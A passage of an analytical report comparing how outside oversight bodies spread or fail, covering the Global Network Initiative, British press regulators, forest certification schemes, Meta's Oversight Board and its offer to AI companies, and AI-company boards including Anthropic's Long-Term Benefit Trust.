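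The process has some safeguards. Human rights groups and other non-company members suggest cases, and if the report omits any of them, the assessor must explain why. Assessors must also state whether they saw enough information, and may not take a job with the company for a year afterwards. But nobody repeats a sample of the assessor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Companies hold half the seats on the Global Network Initiative's board, not counting its independent chair and vice chair. In 2024 the company members included employees of Google and Meta, both of which were due for assessment the next year, according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*. A randomly selected group of trained members now reviews each assessment report first, but the board still makes the final decision.

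The public learns the GNI board's verdict on each company but few of the facts behind it. The GNI combines the case studies into a summary and removes most of the identifying details, so readers usually can't tell which company did what. Each company also publishes its own account of the outcome in a format it chooses.

### Who joined the GNI, and who left

The founders hoped that other companies would follow them, but none had by 2011, according to the Benton Institute's *Sites Like Twitter Absent From Free Speech Pact*. Facebook and Twitter were the most obvious absentees, because protesters in the Middle East were relying on both. They could refuse with few consequences and didn't need to join a weaker body instead. China had blocked both sites since 2009, so neither faced the demands that had embarrassed the founders, and no important customer insisted on membership.

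Facebook joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in May 2013, according to doc.surf's *global network initiative*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Telecom companies had meanwhile formed their own group, the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, which had similar principles but no independent assessments. Seven of them went on from this weaker group to join GNI, becoming observers in February 2016, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative and Telecommunications Industry Dialogue join forces* reports, and full members a year later.

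Observer status probably helped. The Global Network Initiative's *Join GNI* explains that observers pay 30% of the normal fee, which depends on a company's revenue, and take no part in assessments. A trial year lets a hesitant company learn what membership involves without weakening the rules for everyone else, as long as outsiders don't mistake an observer for a full member.

The number of assessed companies grew from three in the first cycle to eleven in 2021 and 2022 (Aung 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*). The GNI listed fifteen for the cycle that began in 2024, including Zoom, Verizon and the Wikimedia Foundation. BT and Vodafone were among the eleven but not the fifteen. Apple, Amazon, TikTok and Twitter (now X) were in neither group.

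*GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) gives GNI's total membership as 125, but most of these members are campaign groups, academics and investors. None of the eighteen members that joined in 2024 was a company.

The label may be most useful to firms like AppLogic Networks, the newest company member. It was formerly Sandvine, which the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2024 for supplying equipment that Egypt used for censorship. *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (Legorreta, 2026) reports that the company has new owners and has promised to focus on democracies. Its joining fits the theory of adverse selection, but full membership also exposes the company to assessment, so it could equally be the kind of firm that the GNI can improve.

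The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2013), a digital rights group, was one of two respected members that left for different reasons. It resigned after Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Companies could not legally discuss the secret orders they received, so the foundation no longer felt able to sign statements that relied on what they told it. It also doubted that even an independent audit would uncover such secret interference. A different appointment rule would not have removed the legal ban on discussing the orders.

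The other departure bears more directly on how a body spreads. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) objected to the terms on which the telecom companies were joining, and said the board had retreated from checking whether companies complied with its standards. The center also thought the GNI's budget, then well under $1 million a year, was far too small. By 2024 the GNI's revenue was still only $1.3 million, including grants from foundations and governments, compared with about $110 million for the nuclear industry's INPO. The comparison is a little unfair because GNI companies pay their assessors separately, but the GNI clearly can't do much checking of its own.

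There is still a good case that the GNI changed companies' conduct, even though it covered only some of them. In its resignation letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave initiatives like the GNI much of the credit for making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance. It noted that many large companies had begun publishing transparency reports and that GNI members were handling human rights cases faster. This is fairly strong evidence because the foundation was explaining why it had lost confidence in the process.

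The recent evidence is mostly about procedures. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) reports that assessments led to advice for Zoom to create a senior human rights function and for the African telecom company MTN to simplify its guidance for local staff. To comply with a European law, Google had relied on risk assessments that the GNI's principles had helped to shape. These are sensible changes, but as with Responsible Care's audits, we can't tell from better procedures whether users were any safer.

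### British newspapers after phone hacking

British publishers set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991, after a government committee had warned that the press would be regulated by law if it didn't regulate itself better. The commission could negotiate corrections and criticise newspapers, but it couldn't fine them or compel evidence. Publishers funded it, and its members included serving editors.

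Britain's Press Complaints Commission failed badly over phone hacking. In 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the practice at the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, went far beyond the one reporter who had gone to prison for it. The commission investigated and reported finding no evidence that the tabloid had misled it. In 2011 the *Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, and the commission withdrew its report. The publisher of the *Express* and *Star* newspapers had already left the commission that January, so it no longer covered the whole national press.

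In 2012, a public inquiry led by the judge Brian Leveson recommended that the press industry create a new, more independent regulator, and that another body check whether the regulator met certain standards. The government established that body, the Press Recognition Panel, by royal charter. Parliament also passed section 40, a strong incentive to join a recognised regulator. A publisher that hadn't joined one would normally have had to pay both sides' legal costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won.

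Most large publishers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014 and has never sought recognition. They argued that the charter gave politicians influence over press regulation, because Parliament could amend it with a two-thirds majority in each house. This was a serious objection, since newspapers have to investigate politicians. But IPSO also served the publishers' own interests, since they controlled the company that funded it. The Media Standards Trust, a charity that campaigned for reform, judged that the plans for IPSO met only 12 of 38 Leveson recommendations.

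In 2016 the panel recognised a different regulator, Impress, whose members are mainly small, local and online publishers. Most of its early money came from a family trust of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. The money passed through a separate charity to protect Impress from interference. Large publishers could still portray Impress as an opponent's project, so its independence from the industry's money didn't make it acceptable to the industry.

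The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither regulator. Each handled complaints itself, and readers already trusted both papers enough that they had little to gain from a regulator's approval, so the firms that stay out aren't always the worst ones.

Ministers never brought section 40 into force. Publishers warned that it could bankrupt a local paper that had done nothing wrong, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A milder provision, which exposed publishers outside a recognised regulator to extra damages for outrageous conduct, took effect in 2015 but didn't persuade the big groups to join one. Large publishers could therefore stay out for more than a decade with almost no penalty. We can't tell how many would have joined if section 40 had taken effect, though their campaign against it suggests they took it seriously.

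IPSO's defenders point out that it covers most national and local newspapers, bars serving editors from ruling on complaints, and can dictate where a correction appears. Joseph Pilling, a former civil servant, reviewed IPSO in 2016 and thought it largely independent and effective, though IPSO had commissioned the review. In 2018 most of its national newspapers accepted compulsory low-cost arbitration, which Leveson had wanted and Impress already offered. The change is some evidence that a recognised rival and the threat of section 40 improved IPSO.

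IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it fined none in its first ten years. Either no publisher misbehaved seriously and systematically in that time, or the power is weaker than it looks. IPSO's wide coverage of publishers doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Two labels for timber

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The next year, environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Independent certifiers inspect forests against its standards, and wood from forests that pass can carry its label. The FSC's members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so a timber company that seeks the label accepts rules that its critics can help to tighten.

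The American Forest & Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) soon afterwards and made it a condition of membership, as the chemical industry had done with Responsible Care. Companies at first reported on themselves, and the rules gave them more freedom. They could still clear-cut, for example, as long as the average cut was no larger than 120 acres. But the association did expel members that failed to comply.

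*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares support for the FSC in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. Companies were more likely to accept it where they depended on foreign buyers whom campaigners could influence. Large Swedish companies, which sold much of their wood to Britain and Germany, mostly embraced it. American companies could refuse more easily because they sold mainly at home and had a strong trade association with its own scheme.

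Small forest owners refused for a different reason. An inspection costs far more per acre for a family's small wood than for a company's vast forest. In 1999, European owners' groups set up another alternative, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which later endorsed the SFI. The Programme covers a much larger area than the FSC, though many forests are certified under both.

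### Did competition lower standards?

The SFI became stricter over time. It added outside audits, separated from the trade association and adopted a board with three chambers much like the FSC's. *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (Overdevest 2010) attributes much of this to public comparisons of the two schemes, which showed buyers where the SFI was weaker. The comparisons mattered because of pressure from retailers. After a campaign by environmental groups, the hardware chain Home Depot promised in 1999 to favour certified wood, so American timber companies had to worry about which certificates it would accept.

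Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020) found in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* that both American programmes generally became more prescriptive, but not always on the same issues. The SFI could therefore add rules without catching up with the FSC. An industry scheme can add many requirements that are cheap to meet and still avoid the expensive ones.

Stricter rules in both schemes also don't prove that competition was good for forests. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon (2014) use a formal model to show that two labels can bring smaller environmental benefits than a campaign group's label alone, because some firms that would have met the strict standard settle for the easier one. But the easier label may also attract firms that would otherwise have joined nothing. Nobody knows how much American timberland would carry the FSC label if the SFI had never existed, so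 the net effect is uncertain.

Defenders of the FSC can also say that it changed conduct without covering most of the industry. *Does Forest Certification Matter?* (Newsom, Bahn and Cashore, 2006) found that FSC certifiers commonly required American operations to improve their management plans, monitoring and protection of streams. The FSC's influence on the SFI would be a further benefit that a count of certified forests leaves out. But the result that matters most to buyers is less deforestation, and Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no evidence that FSC certification achieved this in Mexico.

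### What made refusal cheap

Scandal or public pressure preceded all three bodies as well as the ones that spread, so pressure alone can't explain the difference. Firms that stayed away could keep their customers, because few people choose a social network for its human rights assessments or a newspaper for its regulator. Timber companies were more exposed because a few retailers bought wood for millions of people, and campaigners could press those retailers directly.

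The weaker oversight body doesn't always win. The binding Accord outgrew the looser Alliance because it gave clothing brands relief from union pressure. The FSC could also relieve some of the pressure on timber companies, since its environmental members were often the same groups running the campaigns. Impress could not offer large publishers similar relief.

The alternatives also harmed the bodies they competed with to different degrees. The telecom companies' group didn't stop its members from joining the GNI. IPSO had most large publishers under contract two years before Impress won recognition, so few were left for Impress to recruit. The SFI took many potential members from the FSC but then had to defend itself against unfavourable comparisons with it. IPSO faced less of this pressure, because the Press Recognition Panel can assess only regulators that apply and few readers or advertisers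 asked for the Panel's approval.

Large customers of AI labs could have influence similar to Home Depot's. If a bank or government department required "an independent audit" without defining it, each lab could choose the auditor it found least troublesome. Naming one approved body would prevent this but might give that body an undeserved monopoly. LEED, an American green-building rating system, has tried both approaches. For years it gave credit for certified wood only if the wood carried the FSC label, but in 2016 it began a trial that also accepted the SFI label. This gave builders more choice, but it also gave timber companies less reason to meet the FSC's stricter standard.

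## Meta's Oversight Board and its attempts to serve other companies

After six years, Meta is still the only company its Oversight Board covers. Meta's competitors stayed away from the board, whereas timber companies that disliked the FSC set up their own scheme. Meta has followed the board's rulings on posts throughout those six years, so an oversight body can work without spreading. But the board depends on Meta for its income and for permission to serve other companies, and both were in doubt in 2026.

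The board grew out of a crisis in 2018, when Facebook, as Meta was then called, was under attack over Russian interference in the 2016 American election and over its own role in violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. It had also let Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtain data on millions of users. Noah Feldman, a law professor, suggested a kind of supreme court for the company. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, first mentioned the idea in public that April, about a week before he testified before Congress. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that Meta mainly wanted to win back public trust and cared much less about making better decisions.

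### How Meta's money reaches the board

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, Meta pays into a trust and chooses its trustees, three to six individuals and one corporate trustee. The trust works through an operating company, which signs contracts with the board's members, pays them and employs the staff. The individual trustees manage this company together with the board's co-chairs. The board hears the cases, and neither the trustees nor the managers may interfere with its rulings.

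Meta can't fire an Oversight Board member whose ruling it dislikes, but it chooses the trustees, who help approve the board's budget and have the final say on new members.

Meta also picked the first four co-chairs, then worked with them to recruit the other original members. Today a committee of board members screens candidates and the whole board votes on them. The individual trustees, acting as managers, then appoint or reject each winner within 30 days. Members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. Renewal is automatic for anyone who has fulfilled their contract, so members have little reason to please Meta or the trustees to get another term.

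The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a ruling. These rules are close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended for an independent ethics board. Co-chairs have less protection in their leadership role, because the managers can remove them from it without a board vote, although they remain ordinary members.

### What Meta has to obey

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board selects a tiny fraction of these cases. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region most affected, then drafts a ruling. The other members can comment, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The board aims to finish within 90 days, or 30 if the case is urgent.

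Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It is also supposed to treat identical posts in a similar context the same way, but it decides whether it has the technical capacity to do so. The board's panels can add recommendations about Meta's policies, which the company must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's orders and its recommendations. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, a podcast by Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), the law professor and board member Kenji Yoshino recalls that members were anxious because Hun Sen could have banned Facebook from the country. Meta took the video down but declined to follow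 the board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts.

The board has used its power over posts against Meta's wishes, but the scope of that power is narrow. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, Messenger and several other services, and let Meta refuse requests for information that it considers unnecessary or too sensitive.

The board's scope has grown somewhat. At first it could review only posts that Meta had removed, but since 2021 it has also reviewed posts that Meta left up. In 2024 Douek saw few signs of further expansion. In late 2025 the board began its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

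*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the board had made more than 200 rulings and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75%, without mentioning partial adoption. According to Turner, Meta counts 326 recommendations that it had responded to by the end of 2025, but a response can be a refusal.

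Even an accurate adoption rate would be a poor measure of the board's value, because it counts a new definition in Meta's rulebook the same as a major reform. Douek also objects that the board tracks whether Meta made a change but not whether the change helped anyone. The same problem made it hard to judge Responsible Care by its audits.

### Who can change the rules

Two thirds of the board's members can change the bylaws on membership and committees, but they need Meta's consent to change how they review cases. Meta can change the bylaws on its own obligations after consulting the board, but can't take away an authority it has already granted unless two thirds of the members agree. The individual trustees must also consent to any amendment that Meta or the board makes. Meta and the corporate trustee must both consent to changes to the rules on the trust and the operating company.

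Each side can therefore stop the other from weakening the board's formal powers, but this also lets Meta stop the board from taking on other clients. The bylaws define the board's purpose in terms of Meta's content policies and allow it to review posts on "other services" only if Meta agrees.

The bylaws require that nobody unreasonably withhold consent to an amendment. This may not help the board much, because Meta could argue that protecting its secrets from competitors is reasonable. The bylaws also rank below the trust agreement, the operating company's agreement and the board's charter, which the board might have to change as well.

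### Less money after 2024

Meta committed $130 million to the Oversight Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters figures cited in Tolomia's (2026) *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. Platformer learned in 2026 that Meta had cut funding heavily that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

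In May 2026 the board announced a top-up from Meta to keep it running through 2028. MediaPost, also citing Reuters, puts the top-up at $13 million. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, though the comparison slightly understates Meta's support because the $13 million was in addition to other funding. Meta had already said in April that it was committed to funding the board through 2028, so some of the $13 million may not have been new.

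News reports often put Meta's total contribution at more than $280 million. Its 2019 and 2022 commitments alone add up to $280 million, so the reported total seems to leave out most or all of the money promised in 2024.

The irrevocable trust gave the board security while it held several years of funding. As that money runs down, the trustees have to ask Meta for more. Under the bylaws, Meta decides how much to give after reading the trust's reports on how well the board is working, which means the company reviews the performance of its own overseer.

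### Whether Meta has hollowed out the board

In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. It also stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and relied on users to report them instead. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on big policy changes, but did not consult it about these.

Critics saw this as proof that the board no longer mattered. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* describes an open letter in which a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged all the members to quit. The members stayed and responded through their cases. In April 2025 they complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check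 ending decree*. They made 17 recommendations and ordered Meta to remove posts containing racist slurs. But they upheld its decisions to allow some controversial posts about transgender people, as The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives* reports.

The January 2025 episode is evidence that the board's formal powers were weak from the start. Meta did not reduce them then, because the board had never had a right to be consulted. The board judges posts partly by Meta's own rules, which Meta can rewrite at any time. Members can also apply international human rights law, but they can enforce it only one post at a time.

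Meta still consulted the board, and later asked for its opinion on expanding Community Notes outside the United States. Under Community Notes, users write the corrections that fact-checkers once wrote. The board answered in 2026 that such notes "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checking, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”*.

The signs from 2026 are more worrying. Besides the cuts, Platformer's sources said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. The board had 20 members in July, down from a peak of at least 23 and short of the 40 originally planned. But its formal powers had grown slightly, and its members still criticised Meta in public. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that in October they faulted the company for removing an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings"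 protests in the United States. They also objected to its restrictions on advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president during his election campaign.

On 2 December the board took up another case about a disabled account, announced in the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). So although Meta had reduced the board's resources, the board was still functioning.

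### Independent, but perhaps too cautious

Douek accepts that the board is meaningfully independent and has improved some of Meta's practices, but argues that it avoids the hardest questions and explains its decisions poorly. For example, the board approved a warning screen on a graphic video from Sudan, then five months later rejected one on an image of a dead body in Ukraine. The board may have had a good reason, such as a difference in how gruesome they were, but the second ruling did not discuss the first, so Meta's moderators had to guess how to treat the next such image.

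Douek blames the board's caution more on its position than on its members. If they are too tough, Meta can start ignoring them and the board will look powerless, but if they are too soft, the public will think the board is a sham. Cautious rulings and easily counted recommendations help them avoid both. One member said openly that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely". Douek compares the board to courts under authoritarian rulers, who may let judges be quite independent as long as the judges rule only on a narrow range of matters.

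Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the board's creation from inside Meta, has a more favourable view. In her podcast discussion with Frazier and Yoshino, she says it is misguided to criticise the board for taking so few cases, because many of Meta's mistakes are simple errors that the company is happy to correct. She was surprised by how useful the board's recommendations were. Many outside groups that had doubted the board told her they now loved it, and so did senior Meta executives who had once tried to kill it.

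The outside groups' change of mind is decent evidence in the board's favour, since they had little reason to flatter it. The executives' approval is harder to interpret. They may have found that the members give good advice, or that the advice is rarely much of a burden on the company. From Douek's argument, we would expect an overseer worried about its survival to become popular with the people it oversees.

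There is less disagreement about the source of the board's influence. Yoshino says it has achieved more through recommendations than through binding rulings, many of which only correct obvious blunders. One recommendation led Meta to label manipulated videos. According to *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, others led it to tell users which rule they had broken and to let some first-time offenders avoid a penalty by taking a short lesson. The co-chairs naturally chose flattering examples, but users can see these changes for themselves.

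Binding power still matters. Yoshino asked repeatedly before joining whether the board's rulings would bind Meta, because he did not want to be an ornament. If other candidates felt the same, a purely advisory board would have recruited less impressive members, and Meta might have found their advice easier to ignore.

### Why other platforms stayed away

The board's founders hoped from the beginning that it would extend beyond Facebook. In 2021 members said publicly that other social networks were welcome to join if the project succeeded. The Oversight Board's *Working in Partnership* still offers help to other companies, but mostly encourages them to build their own independent oversight, which would spread the idea without adding companies to the board.

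Other platforms preferred advisory councils. Twitter set up a Trust and Safety Council of outside groups in 2016, and TikTok formed a Content Advisory Council in 2020. Such councils can warn a company about a bad policy but can't overrule the company. Twitter dissolved its council in December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta could not have ended its board so abruptly, because the trust already held several years of funding.

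Yoshino used his contacts at Google, LinkedIn and PayPal to look for new members, but said he had "one door slammed in our face after another". He gives three reasons. Companies saw the board as Meta's and worried that joining a rival's body would expose their secrets, as in the earlier example with four labs. They also expected Meta to get the credit. Finally, they could already read the board's opinions for free, and people at other companies told him that they loved the opinions but saw no reason to pay for them.

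The third reason suggests that the board's credibility conflicts with its spread to other companies. Because the board publishes its reasoning, outsiders can judge it, but rivals can also get much of the benefit of membership without joining.

But openness can't be the whole explanation. The Accord in Bangladesh published its factory inspection reports and still attracted about 200 brands, because it offered them peace with the unions, which they couldn't get by reading the reports. Similarly, a platform can't get an independent ruling on its own mistakes by reading the board's opinions, but apparently no platform thought such rulings were worth much.

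Klonick heard from people at several companies, including TikTok and, informally, YouTube. Some of the companies had considered setting up their own boards but decided against it because they thought their reputations weren't suffering the way Meta's was. If that was their main reason, they would probably have turned down a neutral board too.

Yoshino is more optimistic about a neutral design. He says that if the board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder and it would represent many platforms from the start. Google's behaviour gives his view some support. Google helped found the Global Network Initiative and accepts assessments there alongside Meta, so it doesn't refuse every body that includes a competitor. But the Initiative can't overrule a company's decisions, so Google may have objected to the board's binding rulings as much as to Meta's involvement. TikTok and Twitter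 have also been missing from the Initiative's recent assessments, which fits Klonick's explanation better.

### The European offshoot

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin-based body that opened in 2024 with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, covers several platforms. At first it took disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Setting up the centre required changes to the board's governing documents, and Meta readily agreed to them, according to Engadget.

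The Appeals Centre, by contrast, could take disputes about other companies' platforms because of European law. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute over a platform's decision to an outside body certified by a national regulator, and the platform must deal with that body in good faith. Ireland's regulator certified the Appeals Centre, so TikTok and YouTube users could bring disputes there without either company agreeing to join a competitor's project.

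| | Meta's Oversight Board | Advisory councils | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Meta | One company each | Several platforms |
| Force of its decisions | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Advisory | Not binding |
| Why companies take part | Meta's own commitment | Their own choice | European law |

The Centre has broad reach, but its decisions don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins may still find that the post stays down. European lawmakers required platforms to take part but let them reject the result, whereas Meta volunteered to be bound by the Oversight Board's rulings.

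The Centre also shows that Meta doesn't always object when the trust's money helps oversee competitors. Meta may have found this easier to accept because the law would have exposed it to outside dispute bodies in any case, and because its rivals would face them too.

### The offer to AI companies

The board's members have campaigned for AI oversight since at least December 2025, when Carozza and Nossel (2025) addressed the industry in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. In the Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel then objected that the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models gave users no rights and provided no procedure for resolving conflicts between its aims. She told Engadget that she was not directly pitching the board to Anthropic.

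Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, promised a wider effort in 2026, with industry-wide guidance and more contact with companies, investors and advertisers (Carozza, 2026, *What We're Working on Next*). Investors and advertisers could matter more than the guidance, because they can press a company to accept oversight, as Home Depot pressed timber suppliers. The board's July study found leading AI models reluctant to criticise repressive governments (Constantin, 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*). The study also showed the industry what the board could do, but it was free to anyone, like the board's opinions.

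Yoshino and Lemos offer the most detailed design. They want AI companies to accept overseers who are independent and come from many parts of the world, judge them by standards that the companies can't change at will, and publish the reasoning. At a minimum, they say, such a body needs:

- irrevocable funding
- fixed, staggered terms for members, who can lose their seats only for good cause
- a remit that can adapt as the company's problems change
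- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both

These terms are sensible, and the board already meets most of them. The board's experience suggests that the first term is too weak, since Meta could still cut its next gift even though its earlier ones were irrevocable. To avoid the same problem, an AI company would have to promise money many years ahead or share the cost with others. Yoshino seems to recognise this when he says that everyone should pay.

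He doubts, however, that a company can open its own body to competitors later. He thinks inviting other labs into an arrangement like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would fail for the same reasons the board's invitations did. If labs insist on founding their own bodies, each will need a separate one. Even with shared funding, he would want more than one overseer so that none became too powerful.

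It is also unclear how well the board's methods would suit AI. Frazier, a law professor, points out that judging an AI product takes much more technical knowledge, time and money than judging an offensive post. The board had no engineers as members when Douek reviewed it in 2024. A 90-day review might work for a complaint about how a chatbot treated a user, but would be very slow for a lab racing to release a model. The members' experience is much more relevant to disputes about speech and users' rights than to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

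AI companies' interest in the board is hard to gauge. A source familiar with the board told Engadget in April 2026 that some companies had privately signalled they were open to working with it. The board had asked Meta in autumn 2025 to approve the changes to the board's governing documents that such work would require, and Meta had not said whether it would. This account rests largely on one anonymous source, though a board spokesperson confirmed that the board was discussing "the evolution of its model" with Meta.

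Meta has an obvious reason to hesitate about letting the board advise other companies. Its staff have briefed board members on how its moderation systems work, and it now competes fiercely with those companies. Yet in March 2026 Turner wrote for Meta that the board was "increasingly positioned to serve as an industry-wide resource". Meta may be happy for other companies to learn from the board but much less happy for them to become its clients.

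According to Platformer, one option in the negotiations was a break with Meta in which the trust would create a new entity to do similar work for other platforms. That could ease concerns about Meta's influence, but the new entity would need other funding. It would also start without the binding commitment from Meta that has given the board most of its credibility.

The Oversight Board continued its campaign on 1 October with *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers. By early December, no AI company had publicly agreed to come under the board's oversight. Yoshino would like to see it happen but expects that AI companies won't create anything comparable until they face a crisis as bad as Facebook's in 2018.

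## Boards and trusts created by single AI companies

Several technology companies set up outside bodies to oversee AI before Meta's board ruled on its first post. DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google owns, chose a panel of reviewers for its health business in 2016. Axon set up an ethics board in 2018, and Google set up an advisory council in 2019. All three could only advise the company that appointed them, and none survives in its original form. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried a stronger arrangement, in which a separate body chooses most or all of the company's directors.

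### Three bodies that could only advise

Google's council was the shortest-lived. In March 2019 the company picked eight outsiders, including several academics, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They were supposed to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. One of the academics withdrew, and Google dissolved the council before it met. The company promised to find other ways to get outside opinions, but it doesn't seem to have announced a similar council since.

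The council failed because Google had chosen every member itself and so took all the blame for an unpopular choice. The council also had no legal existence of its own, and Google could end it with a short statement. Funding can't explain the failure, because the council never did any work that Google's money could have influenced.

DeepMind's reviewers lasted more than two years and did real work. DeepMind's Streams app warned hospital staff about patients with kidney damage. Critics objected to a deal that gave the company the records of 1.6 million patients at a London hospital group. DeepMind then appointed nine reviewers, mostly senior figures from medicine and public life. It didn't pay them, but it gave them a budget for outside experts and let them question its staff and publish a yearly report. In June 2018 they warned that the company could gain too much power over hospitals that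 used its technology.

That November, Google announced that it would take over the Streams team. DeepMind closed the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one, and Google did not replace it. The reviewers' criticism probably had little to do with the closure. Rules on funding and appointments would not have saved the panel, because a company can remove an overseer by moving the work being overseen.

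Axon's board had the most influence of the three while it lasted. Axon funded it and chose its first members. In 2019 the company accepted the board's advice to keep face recognition off its police body cameras. In 2022 most members opposed even a small police trial of Taser-carrying drones. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Most of the board resigned, and Axon paused the plan amid the outcry.

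In December 2025 police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces. Axon had therefore followed its board's advice against such cameras for about six years, although it could have dropped the advice at any time. Most of the board members who gave the advice had left long before the test began.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders wanted an overseer that would be harder to get rid of. According to Anthropic, they wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust into the company's investment documents in 2021. They introduced the trust in 2023. Noah Feldman, the law professor who had suggested a supreme court for Facebook, was one of their advisers.

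Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

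But the public can't use this status to hold the directors to their purpose, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder. The trust holds the only Class T share, which has no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors.

The trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by its legal designers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, that the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

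Anthropic's trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees now elect new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and one who wants to stay must satisfy the other trustees rather than the company.

Anthropic still has some influence over the appointments. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees had to consult its directors and chief executive about them. Zinner reports that the trustees must now notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Anthropic has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

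Anthropic's trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. This right seems broader than that of Meta's board, but the trustees still depend on the company for much of their information.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's listing documents give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can influence a model release only by giving advice and choosing directors. They also get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

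Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trustees' power to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice. With that right alone, trustees who learn of a planned sale still need the directors to stop it.

### Is the trust strong enough?

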